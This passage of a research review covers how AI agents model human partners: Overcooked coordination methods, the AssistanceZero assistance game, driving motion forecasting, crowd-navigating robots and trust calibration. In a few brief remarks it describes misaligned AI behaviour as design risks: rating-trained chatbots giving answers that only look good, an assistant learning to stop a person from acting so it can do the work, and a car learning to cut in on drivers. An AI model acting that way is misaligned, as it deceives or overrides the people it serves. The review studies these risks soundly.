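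Jha and colleagues then tested their kitchen agent with 80 people, 40 in the Coordination Ring layout and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agent had never seen either layout, but it scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in them. It also bumped into people less often than any other agent did, and people rated it the least frustrating and the best at adapting to them.

Another method, E3T, scored highest. It trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and includes a network that predicts the partner's next action. People rated E3T as less adaptive. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent scored lower partly because it adapted to people even when they played badly, and moved out of their way even when this lowered the score. But E3T had also trained in the test kitchens, so its higher score doesn't show that predicting the partner helped. In 100 kitchens new to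 every agent, E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored no points.

### Are explicit models of people unnecessary?

Training in varied kitchens uses one practice partner, no human data and no component that predicts what anyone will do. If it produces an agent that people like working with, it's reasonable to ask why anyone should build a model of people. Gessler and colleagues found that practice from unfamiliar positions removed much of the performance loss between agents that hadn't trained together, which supports the same objection.

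But an agent may model its partner even without a component built for that purpose. Jha and colleagues' agents failed to learn without a memory of earlier steps. Memory could let an agent adjust to its partner during a round, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found in agents that had never been rewarded for prediction. So the success of training in varied kitchens suggests, at most, that designers don't need to build the partner model themselves, not that modelling a partner is useless.

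To test this, researchers have to compare agents that differ only in whether they predict their partner. Two studies from 2026 come close.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues trained E3T in varied kitchens, but it scored 28 in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for their own method. The partner's randomness seems to have made learning harder when the kitchens kept changing.

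In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Patrick Zhang, Yancheng Liang and colleagues (2026) made the combination of diverse partners and environments work with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first trained several agents separately by self-play, each in a wide range of kitchens, and saved early, middle and late versions of each agent. A new agent then practised in the same range of kitchens with these saved versions, which no longer learned.

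The methods are easy to confuse, so the table sets out what each one varies.

| Method | Practice partners | Practice kitchens | Trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with a clone | Itself, then a clone of people | One | Nothing |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 32 agents at three stages of training | One | Nothing |
| E3T | A partly random copy of itself | One | The partner's next action |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | Itself | Many | Nothing |
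| CECP | Six agents at several stages of training | Many | The next state of the kitchen |

Varied partners are still useful because agents trained in many kitchens can develop different habits. In one position in Counter Circuit, where a cook holds an onion just below a pot, some practice partners usually moved left and others usually turned up towards the pot. In a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at one of two places, an agent trained only with itself scored about half as much as CECP when both the partner and the meeting places were new.

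CECP also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen. A network with memory summarises the round so far as a latent representation *z*. A second network uses *z* and the agent's own action *a* to predict the next state *s*′, with

prediction loss = −log P(*s*′ | *z*, *a*).

Training then maximises

average score − λ × prediction loss,

where the average covers all the practice partners and kitchens, and λ sets how much the prediction matters. Suppose the partner is holding an onion and facing a pot. The AI already knows what it will do itself, so to predict how many onions the pot will hold next, it has to anticipate the partner. The agent doesn't use the predicted state to choose its action. It chooses from *z*, so prediction is only an exercise that encourages *z* to hold useful information.

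When Patrick Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction component, scores with unfamiliar AI partners were clearly lower throughout training. This is direct evidence that learning to predict helps. But the next state also depends on how the kitchen works, such as when a soup finishes cooking. Removing the component therefore can't show whether the agent had cooperated better because it could predict its partner or because it understood the kitchen better.

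### The trial with 73 people

Patrick Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchen layouts, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial, each person played one round of 200 time steps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. CECP hadn't trained in either layout, but it scored significantly higher than all the other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and the method that varies only the kitchens. People also rated CECP as the best at adapting to them, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

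The trial didn't include E3T, which had outscored the varied-kitchen method in the earlier study with people, or a version of CECP without the prediction component. It therefore shows that CECP as a whole works well with people, but not how much of its success comes from prediction.

Having more varied practice partners doesn't seem to explain the result by itself. CoMeDi, one of the rival methods, deliberately trains partners that behave differently from one another. Its partners averaged higher than CECP's (0.43 versus 0.30) on a measure of how differently they acted in the same situations, yet CECP did better with people.

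### What the agent learned about its partner

Patrick Zhang and colleagues trained probes on *z*. The probes could identify whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and they became more accurate as the round went on. Probes trained on the memory of an agent that had practised only with itself did not show this.

The information affected what the agent did. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot held two onions, the right-hand pot held one, and the agent had an onion to add. With a skilled partner, it usually put the onion in the nearer right-hand pot, apparently because it expected the partner to bring another. With a less skilled partner, it tended to fill the top pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The visible situation was the same in both cases, so the agent's choice seems to have depended on what it had seen the partner do earlier.

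When the researchers applied the probes to rounds with people, the players the probes classed as late-stage partners had reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though class and experience matched only loosely. CECP also predicted people's movements better than chance, and was more accurate in rounds with higher scores. Skilled people may be easier to predict, or predictable people may be easier to work with.

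Patrick Zhang and colleagues concluded that *z* captures a partner's general skill rather than detailed intentions. The partner's skill may be all an agent needs to know when both cooks always want to deliver soup. This information would help less if the agent had to know which of two dishes the person was making.

### Having a prediction and using it

CECP never uses its prediction when it acts. Beiwen Zhang, Yongheng Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, compared agents that use their predictions when they act with agents that don't. The language model GPT-4o wrote two sets of if-then rules, called policy trees. One tree predicts what the partner is doing. For example, if the partner has just picked up an onion and is still holding it, they are probably about to put it in a pot. The other tree chooses the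 AI's action. If soup is ready and the first tree predicts that the person will deliver it, the second can send the AI to fetch onions for the next pot.

The language model revises the trees over ten rounds of testing. In one case, the AI kept fetching dishes while a pot still needed onions. Fixing this and other faults raised its average score from 160 to 187. The finished trees are ordinary code, so the AI can act without waiting for a language model, and people can read its rules.

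Beiwen Zhang and colleagues tested three versions:

- The full version predicts what the partner is doing and uses this to choose its action.
- The "prediction only" version has the language model write the prediction tree first, but the action tree doesn't use its output.
- The "no prediction" version has only an action tree.

The table shows their average scores with AI partners that played no part in writing the trees, averaged over both starting positions.

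| Kitchen | Full version | Prediction only | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 181 | 176 | 167 |
| Coordination Ring | 164 | 169 | 155 |
| Counter Circuit | 117 | 112 | 106 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 257 | 262 | 251 |
| Forced Coordination | 49 | 55 | 47 |

On average, thinking about the partner while writing the rules added about 10 points per round, the value of half a soup. Using the prediction during play added nothing more, and in three kitchens it lowered the score.

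Beiwen Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers at a local university, nearly all new to Overcooked, and gave each at least five practice rounds. With these human partners, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, followed by the "prediction only" version and then the one without prediction. Most of the differences between the full version and the other two were statistically significant.

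This is the most direct evidence here that acting on a prediction of what someone is doing can improve cooperation with people. Beiwen Zhang and colleagues suggest that such predictions are less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret, as an AI partner's may be. For example, assuming that someone holding an onion is about to use it works for a person who is trying to cook, but perhaps not for a self-play agent with odd habits. The result still needs repeating because the study had only 20 volunteers, all aged 18 to 30, and each played only two rounds with each version.

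### When the helper doesn't know the goal

In all these kitchens, the AI knows from the start that its partner wants to deliver soup. An assistance game removes this advantage. A person and an AI assistant act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. If *θ* stands for the person's goal, both receive

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

at each step, where *s* is the state, *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ is the assistant's. The person chooses actions knowing *θ*, while the assistant has to infer it from what has happened so far.

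Developers often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This can teach a model to give answers that only look good. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person gets what they wanted, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them. The assistant also has a reason to find out more before it acts. Suppose a correct block in a building earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant is 40% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so it should wait. If it watches the person for a moment and becomes 90% sure, the same move is worth 0.8.

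*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game in which a person and an AI assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant can't consider them one at a time, as many forms of inverse planning do.

A standard method of learning by trial and error failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several improvements, it built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that one of these improvements, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, could be dangerous because an assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

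AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its network has four outputs:

- which actions look promising
- how well the rest of the game is likely to go
- which type of block belongs at each place in the finished house
- what the person will do next.

The assistant uses these to simulate possible futures before it acts. Since it doesn't know the goal, it averages over the possibilities:

expected reward = Σ P(*θ* | *history*) × *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*).

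With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the person had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its simulations after training, so its advantage doesn't depend on extra computation while it helps.

### Which imitation of people to practise with

Training the assistant required a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people. Some tried to build the house as efficiently as possible, and some were clones trained on 18 recorded games by five people. Others, called piKL models, combined a clone with planning to make progress on the house while still acting much like people. The table compares four of the eight with real people building alone.

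| Simulated person | Prediction loss (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Trained by AlphaZero, which plans ahead | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The efficient builders were far too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up and it finished too little of the house. The piKL models, which add planning to the clone, made slightly worse predictions but much more realistic progress, so a low prediction loss is not enough to make a good practice partner. The piKL models also seemed to produce the best assistants, and Laidlaw and colleagues used one to train the assistant they tested with people.

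In that study, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate human builders and helpers. Participants rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitating assistant's at 1.7. With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer building actions than when working alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed other extra blocks itself.

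These results support inferring what a person wants when the goal is hidden. MindZero's small trial with household tasks also supports this. But the imitating assistant differed from AssistanceZero in its whole training method, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from predicting the house and how much from predicting the person's actions. AssistanceZero also learned from a large set of example houses in which the goal was always available as a training signal, and no such set exists for most things people want.

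### Weaknesses of the tests

Most of the trials were small and short. Carroll and colleagues divided 60 participants among three agents, or about 20 for each. In the CECP trial, participants judged each agent on a single round. People who work with an AI for weeks would have time to learn its habits, and an agent that helps a beginner might get in the way of the same person later.

Testing with human proxies is cheaper than testing with people, but proxies leave out some of what people do. Carroll and colleagues' proxy didn't learn during a game, which may have exaggerated the benefit of practising with a clone. The proxies in the CECP tests still relied on Carroll and colleagues' 2019 recordings, with only three to five games per kitchen.

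The cooking game Overcooked dominates this research. Patrick Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. It is convenient because its rules are simple and its scores are easy to compare. But the shared goal never changes and both cooks can usually see everything, so an agent has little to infer about its partner.

The team's score also may not show who did the work. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), people played 20 rounds in a copy of Cramped Room with either a self-play agent or another person. The analysis excluded inactive players, leaving 23 people who had played with the agent and 18 human pairs. The human pairs improved steadily. Teams with the agent showed no significant improvement, although the people in them gradually took over more of the deliveries. McDonald and Gonzalez explain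 that the agent could do most of the job by itself, which probably masked what people were learning. They intended the study mainly to demonstrate their software, but the same problem applies to any comparison based on the team's score.

Suppose an AI can deliver six dishes alone, and a person's help raises the total to seven. If better predictions doubled the value of that help, the team would deliver eight. Judged by total deliveries, a faster AI that ignored the person and delivered nine would still look like the better teammate. Researchers could avoid this mistake by also reporting what each agent scores alone.

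They could also use kitchens where one cook can't do everything. Forced Coordination is the only standard kitchen that guarantees this. The trials of varied kitchens and of CECP with real people both left it out.

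## How do cars and robots predict the people around them?

Pedestrians are harder to predict than cooks in Overcooked, who choose between six actions and always want to deliver soup. A pedestrian can walk in any direction, for reasons a passing car can't determine. Designers of self-driving cars therefore concentrate on motion forecasting, which means predicting where each road user will be over the next few seconds, and seldom try to work out why. Mistakes also matter more on the road than in the game, where two cooks who try to enter the same square stay where they are.

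### From tracks to a plan

Many self-driving systems work in three stages. Perception locates the other road users, prediction forecasts their movements, and planning chooses the car's own path. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual inputs to prediction as the recent movements of nearby road users (their "tracks"), a map of the lanes, and signals such as traffic lights. The output is normally several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability.

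The self-driving car company Waymo runs public benchmarks for this task. In its *Interaction Prediction* challenge, a program receives a map and one second of recorded movement, then predicts the next eight seconds for two road users who affect each other. It can submit up to six forecasts, each with a confidence score. Every forecast covers both road users because their predicted paths must be compatible. For example, if a cyclist and a turning car are both heading for the same spot, one has to cross after the other.

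Planners differ in how they use the forecasts. A single-future planner uses only the most probable path for each road user and replans frequently in case that path is wrong. A contingency planner prepares for several futures, but all its plans begin with the same moves. For example, a car behind a cyclist who may turn or go straight can slow down slightly now, then brake or pass once the cyclist's direction is clear.

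### Measuring the error

The most common error measure is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE. For each forecast path, it averages the distance between the predicted and actual positions over all the time steps. It then keeps the result for the best path:

minADE = min over *k* of (1/*T*) Σ ‖*y*ₜᵏ − *y*ₜ‖,

where *y*ₜᵏ is the position at time *t* in forecast *k*, *y*ₜ is the actual position and *T* is the number of time steps.

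Suppose a car reaches a T-junction and is equally likely to turn left or right. A program forecasts both turns, and the car goes left. The table shows the distance in metres between each forecast and the car's real position. The last row is for a path halfway between the two turns.

| Forecast | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
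| Turns right | 2.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 10.1 |
| Average of the two | 1.1 | 4.1 | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The first two forecasts together have a minADE of 1.0 metre. The average path has a minADE of 5.1 metres and runs straight ahead, where there is no exit from the junction. A planner that relied on the average path would keep clear of that space and treat both exits the car could actually take as free.

A network that can give only one forecast may still learn this average. If the two turns end 20 metres apart, the middle path always misses by 10 metres, a squared error of 100. A forecast of either turn misses by 0 or 20 metres, an average squared error of 200. The middle path therefore scores better in training that minimises squared error, even though nobody takes it.

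MinADE ignores the probabilities, so the program would still score 1.0 if it had given the left turn a 1% chance. Average distance can also mislead researchers who use it to judge a car's own driving, because a sensible path may differ from the recorded driver's. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road, and in some of them had experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. Their alternative to average distance rewards a planner for staying close to paths that the experts rated highly.

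### Learning several futures from one recording

Each recording used to train a network shows only what a driver did, not what the driver might have done instead. The usual remedy is to have the network produce several forecasts and to correct only the closest one. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), this often produces near-duplicates with similar confidence scores, which waste the limited number of forecasts.

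ModeSeq makes its forecasts in order, and each one depends on those before it. In training, the method treats the first forecast that comes close enough to the real path as correct and all the others as wrong, even any that were also close. This pushes later forecasts towards different futures. A faster version produces all the forecasts at once but keeps this order.

The faster version won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. Its minADE was 0.77 metres, compared with 1.91 for Waymo's simple baseline and 0.92 for the next-best entry that Zhou and colleagues list. Its miss rate was still 38%, which is the share of cases where none of its forecasts was close enough for all the road users involved. For a fast vehicle, a forecast eight seconds ahead is "close enough" if it is within 3 metres sideways and 6 metres along the vehicle's path. According to *Challenges*, Waymo isn't holding formal contests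 in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboards.

Better coverage of possible futures can slightly increase the distance error. In a separate test with single road users, ModeSeq's way of giving credit lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6% but raised the distance error (minADE) by 1.4 centimetres.

### Does a smaller error mean better driving?

Bouzidi and colleagues connected several forecasting methods to two planners and had each combination drive through 50 simulated scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. They scored the driving from 0 to 1 based on progress, comfort and safety. If the car was at fault in a collision, it scored 0 for that scene.

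| Forecasting method | minADE in the simulation (metres) | Score with single-future planner | Score with contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple physics, without a map | 1.52 (six paths) or 2.93 (one path) | 0.697 | 0.748 |

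With the single-future planner, simple physics did as well as the best neural network in the table. With the contingency planner, all the networks did better than simple physics. The highest driving score came from MTR-Mini, which wasn't the most accurate network and has 86% fewer parameters than MTR.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of network. Even with perfect predictions of what everyone else would do, the single-future planner caused collisions in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the contingency planner. The single-future planner also drove jerkily when the most probable forecast kept switching between futures, much as the systems compared with MindZero kept turning round in the gridworld because their guesses changed. MinADE scores each forecast separately, so it doesn't measure this switching.

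With only 50 scenes, one collision changes the rate by two percentage points, so small differences between networks may be due to chance. The other road users followed recorded movements and didn't react to the car.

In a larger Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving to train models that generate small movements one after another, as a language model generates text. Models trained with more computing power made better forecasts. After brief extra training to follow a route, they also failed less often when driving in simulation. A failure was a collision, or much more or less progress than the human driver had made.

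Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared models with different designs, while theirs changed only the scale of one design. But their forecasting model also did the driving, so it may have driven better because it imitated drivers more closely rather than because it predicted other road users more accurately. Bouzidi and colleagues kept forecasting and planning separate, so their experiment tests more directly whether better forecasts improve driving.

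Large improvements in forecasting probably help, at least when the planner can plan for several possible futures. The small differences at the top of the leaderboards are much less informative. Bouzidi and colleagues note that only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on a Waymo leaderboard, while their contingency planner performed well with average forecasting errors of up to about 1.3 metres.

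Measures based on more than distance may better predict how well a planner drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners that had published results on two benchmarks, one that scores their planned paths and one that has them drive in simulation. A combined score for safety and progress ranked the planners in nearly the same order as the simulation (a correlation of 0.90). Some very cautious planners did well on the first benchmark but lost points in simulation for driving too slowly.

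### The freezing robot problem

An extremely cautious robot can get stuck in a crowd. If it forecasts each person's path separately, its forecasts become less certain the further ahead it looks, until the areas people might occupy fill the room. The robot then finds no safe path, so it stops or makes a long detour. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem.

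Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts of people's movements wouldn't be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd if they treat those movements as independent of the robot's. A group walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap for a robot to pass through. People get through such groups because others make room for them. During one test in a cafeteria, a robot that didn't account for this swerved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

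Trautman's solution was to forecast the robot and the people together. A statistical model called a Gaussian process, trained on recorded walks, gives a probability to each path a person might take. The method then multiplies these probabilities by a factor ψ:

P(*all paths*) ∝ P(*robot's path*) × P(*person 1's path*) × P(*person 2's path*) × … × ψ.

The factor is close to 1 if everyone keeps well apart and much lower if any two come too close. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and recalculates.

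For example, suppose a robot meets someone in a corridor. Considered alone, the person has a 90% chance of staying in the middle and a 10% chance of moving aside. If the robot keeps going, ψ is 0.02 when the person stays in the middle and 0.9 when they move aside. Multiplying each probability by its ψ gives 0.018 and 0.09. Scaled to sum to 1, these give the person an 83% chance of moving aside, so the robot can continue.

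Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, over 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. The best version of the method also considered where each person might be going, such as the pizza counter. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, it performed about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't expect cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often as this version, and more than twice as often as a basic version that assumed one destination per person. A simpler planner, which mainly reacted to its immediate surroundings, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

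This is good evidence from real people that modelling cooperation can make a robot safer. But an operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved around it. People also have to notice a robot before they can make room for it. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so Trautman and colleagues gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The corridor calculation would still give a person looking at a phone an 83% chance of moving aside.

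### Planning around people's reactions

Trautman's robot forecasts everyone's movements together. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a self-driving car should instead work out how a person would respond to each of its possible plans, then choose the plan with the best result. If *u* is the car's plan and *h*(*u*) is the person's best response to it, the car maximises

*R*(*u*, *h*(*u*)),

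where *R* is the car's reward. To predict the response, the car uses a reward function for human drivers, learned from examples of their driving. The method avoids an endless regress by assuming that the person simply responds to what the car does, without trying to influence it in return.

In a driving simulator, this produced behaviour that nobody had programmed directly. The car merged in front of a human driver because it predicted they would slow down. At a junction, it reversed slightly to encourage the other driver to go first.

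The same reasoning could lead a car to cut in on other drivers. Most drivers brake to avoid a crash, so a car rewarded for its own progress will learn that cutting in usually works. Suppose merging now saves the car five seconds but delays each of three drivers behind it by two seconds. The car merges if it counts only its own time, but waits if it gives everyone's time equal weight, because the drivers behind would lose six seconds in total.

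A car that always gives way has the opposite problem. It may never find a gap, and other drivers may learn to take advantage of it, like the person who always goes first because the AI cook lets them. Designers have to decide how assertive a car should be. In simulations, Baniodeh and colleagues had the car generate 128 possible paths and choose one close to the others, with a bonus for making progress. They adjusted the bonus so that all their models were about equally assertive.

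Even a car designed to be considerate is in danger if it relies on a person to brake and that person hasn't seen it. It needs a way to detect when people aren't behaving as it predicted.

### When a person stops fitting the model

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats the Boltzmann rule's rationality parameter β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently describes the person. If the person does something unlikely under the model, the robot lowers its estimate of β and makes its forecast less certain.

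Suppose a robot thinks someone is walking to a door. At each step, the person can head for the door or veer left or right, and veering counts as two extra steps. The robot considers two values of β. If β = 2, the person heads for the door 96% of the time and veers to each side about 1.8% of the time. If β = 0.1, the person heads for the door 38% of the time and veers to each side 31% of the time. The robot starts out 90% confident that β = 2.

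Then the person veers left. Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.016 for β = 2 and 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.031 for β = 0.1. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, β = 0.1 has a probability of 66%. The table shows how the forecast for the next step changes.

| Observed so far | Probability that β = 0.1 | Next step: towards the door | Next step: left | Next step: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 91% | 5% | 5% |
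| One step left | 66% | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Two steps left | 97% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

If the robot avoids anywhere the person has more than a 10% chance of stepping, at first it only has to keep off the path to the door. After the person takes one unexpected step, it also has to keep clear of both sides. It does this without determining whether the person is avoiding a puddle, has changed their mind or is just wandering.

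The robot regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. In this example, a step to one side favours the lower β by about 18 to 1, while a step towards the door favours the higher β by only 2.5 to 1. After two steps left, the person has to take four steps towards the door before the robot again considers the higher β more likely.

Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a person. They combined the forecasts with a worst-case limit on how far the aircraft could stray from its planned path, which let them state the level of safety as a probability. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for this kind of prediction.

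Wider forecasts make a robot safer when there is space to go around people. In a dense crowd, these forecasts can cover every path, causing the robot to freeze again. A robot in a crowd needs to expect some cooperation but notice when a particular person isn't cooperating.

### Anticipating a person in shared work

A robot that works with someone at a table can use its predictions to choose what to contribute next, as well as to keep out of the way. Mangalindan and colleagues tested a robot arm that did this by inferring its partner's private picture of the structure they were building. It first gave each of the four possible pictures a probability of 25%, and the average probability of the correct one rose after each of its two updates.

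Inferring the picture saved about one step per structure in this small trial, but it may not have saved time, because the robot had to run a language model for each possible picture. Mangalindan and colleagues reported steps, not minutes, and didn't measure safety. The program that checked the robot's moves tested whether each piece would fit and be supported, but not whether the arm would stay clear of the person's hands. Because the person and the robot took turns, this was less of a problem than it would be if both reached for pieces at once.

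## When do people trust an AI partner that predicts them?

A robot that predicts its partner well is of little use if the partner keeps stopping it, and it can be dangerous if the partner never checks its work. People also form a model of the AI, including how far they can depend on it. Trust is a person's belief that the AI will do its job, while reliance is what the person does, such as letting the AI act or accepting its advice. Trust is calibrated if reliance rises and falls with the AI's reliability.

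### Measuring trust and reliance

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured trust and reliance while people and a robot arm cleared a table. To measure trust, they averaged each person's answers to a standard questionnaire, giving a score from 1 to 7. Its four questions ask how predictable the robot is, how far the person can count on it, whether it will cope with similar situations, and how much the person trusts it overall. To measure reliance, they recorded whether people let the arm continue when it reached for an object or stepped in and picked up the object themselves.

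The table shows the points for each outcome. The last row, calculated from the other rows, gives the chance of success above which letting the robot try is the better choice.

| | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success needed | Above 0% | 67% | 75% |

Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should let it take the can but not the glass. People may therefore step in as much because of what is at stake as because they lack trust, and letting the robot take a bottle gives almost no information about how much they trust it.

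When an AI only gives advice, researchers can count how often people accept its answer over their own. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, did this for cases where the person and the AI disagreed, since agreement doesn't show whether the AI influenced the person. But a high acceptance rate doesn't show that people judge the AI's answers well. Suppose an AI is right in eight out of ten disagreements over yes-or-no questions. A person who always accepts its answer is right 80% of the time. A person who accepts eight answers in ten at random is right only 68% of the time, while a person who accepts only the eight correct answers is right every time.

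Research on AI partners that model people tends to run three claims together:

- The team performs better.
- People feel that the AI understands them.
- People rely on the AI when they should, and not when they shouldn't.

Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, when people rated an agent trained in varied kitchens as the best at adapting to them, they were describing how it felt to play with it.

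### Feeling understood by an AI cook

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the first two claims in a single experiment. People made burgers with an AI cook in a ring-shaped kitchen based on Counter Circuit. The three kinds of burger share ingredients, so one action rarely reveals which burger a cook is making. Orders expire, and beef left too long in the pan catches fire.

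The AI used the language model GPT-4o mini. Every 75 time steps, the version with theory of mind reviewed the game so far and wrote a short note about the person's habits and plans, such as a tendency to start with the most urgent orders. It then used the note to choose its actions and messages. The other version did not write these notes. Because the language model was too slow to control every move, both versions followed a set of rules that the model could adjust during play.

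Each person played three rounds with each version, without knowing which was which. Zhang and colleagues also divided people into four groups according to who could send messages. The AI could write messages of fewer than ten words, while people chose from 11 prepared messages. The researchers excluded people for incomplete or inactive participation, which left 68 people aged 18 to 34.

The table shows the average of people's best scores, and how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the AI understood them.

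| Who could send messages | Score without theory of mind | Score with it | Felt understood without it | Felt understood with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| Only the AI | 168.5 | 169.7 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 | 3.44 | 3.83 |

Theory of mind made no significant difference to the scores. The largest gap was 7 points, less than half the value of the lowest-scoring burger. In an earlier check with a rule-based program as the partner, the agent averaged 136 points with theory of mind and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues took this as proof that theory of mind helped, but each version played only ten games and the scores varied widely, so the gap could be due to chance.

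The result for feeling understood is also less clear than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues report that people in every group felt better understood by the version with theory of mind, a statistically significant effect. But in the group where only the person could send messages, the average rating was lower for that version. Across all 68 people, the averages differ by less than a tenth of a point. People also said they understood the version with theory of mind slightly better, but that effect was even smaller.

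Messages seemed to hinder teams, which scored lowest when both sides could send them and highest when nobody could. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and many said that sending them was a distraction from cooking. Those who received messages found them hard to follow and watched what the AI did instead. Some noticed that its messages didn't match its actions. When people explained why they felt understood, they usually said that the AI had done jobs that complemented theirs and hadn't repeated their work. An AI could give this impression by dividing the work sensibly, without inferring anything about the person.

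The questionnaires had no questions about trust, and people had no chance to accept or override the AI's decisions. The study therefore can't show whether theory of mind leads people to rely on an AI appropriately.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) cites the burger study to argue that good collaboration doesn't require an AI with theory of mind, and that helping people understand the AI matters more. The study only weakly supports this, since people's understanding of the AI barely changed. Theory of mind may also improve performance in some tasks, even though it didn't in the burger kitchen. *DPMT* (2025) describes an agent that acts quickly while a slower process infers what its partner knows, how they think and what they intend. The agent outperformed other methods in human–AI experiments, especially on complex maps. The if-then rules that GPT-4o wrote for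 Overcooked also worked best with people when the rules used predictions of what the person was doing.

### Movements that reveal a goal

People in the burger study judged the AI mainly by its actions, so an AI may be easier to work with if its movements make its goal clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that designers had often treated as one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define them as follows:

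- Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently.
- Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People write legibly when someone else has to read the words, but use their usual scrawl in a diary.

To plan legible motion, the robot applies inverse planning to itself. It assumes that the observer expects efficient movement and works out which goal they would infer from the path so far. If *C* is the cost of a path, and the robot considers only the cheapest way to finish, then

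P(*goal* | *path so far*) ∝ exp(*C*(start to goal) − *C*(path so far) − *C*(here to goal)) × P(*goal*).

The exponent is minus the extra cost of the robot's detour, assuming it is heading for that goal. The robot then searches for a path that makes its real goal highly probable early on.

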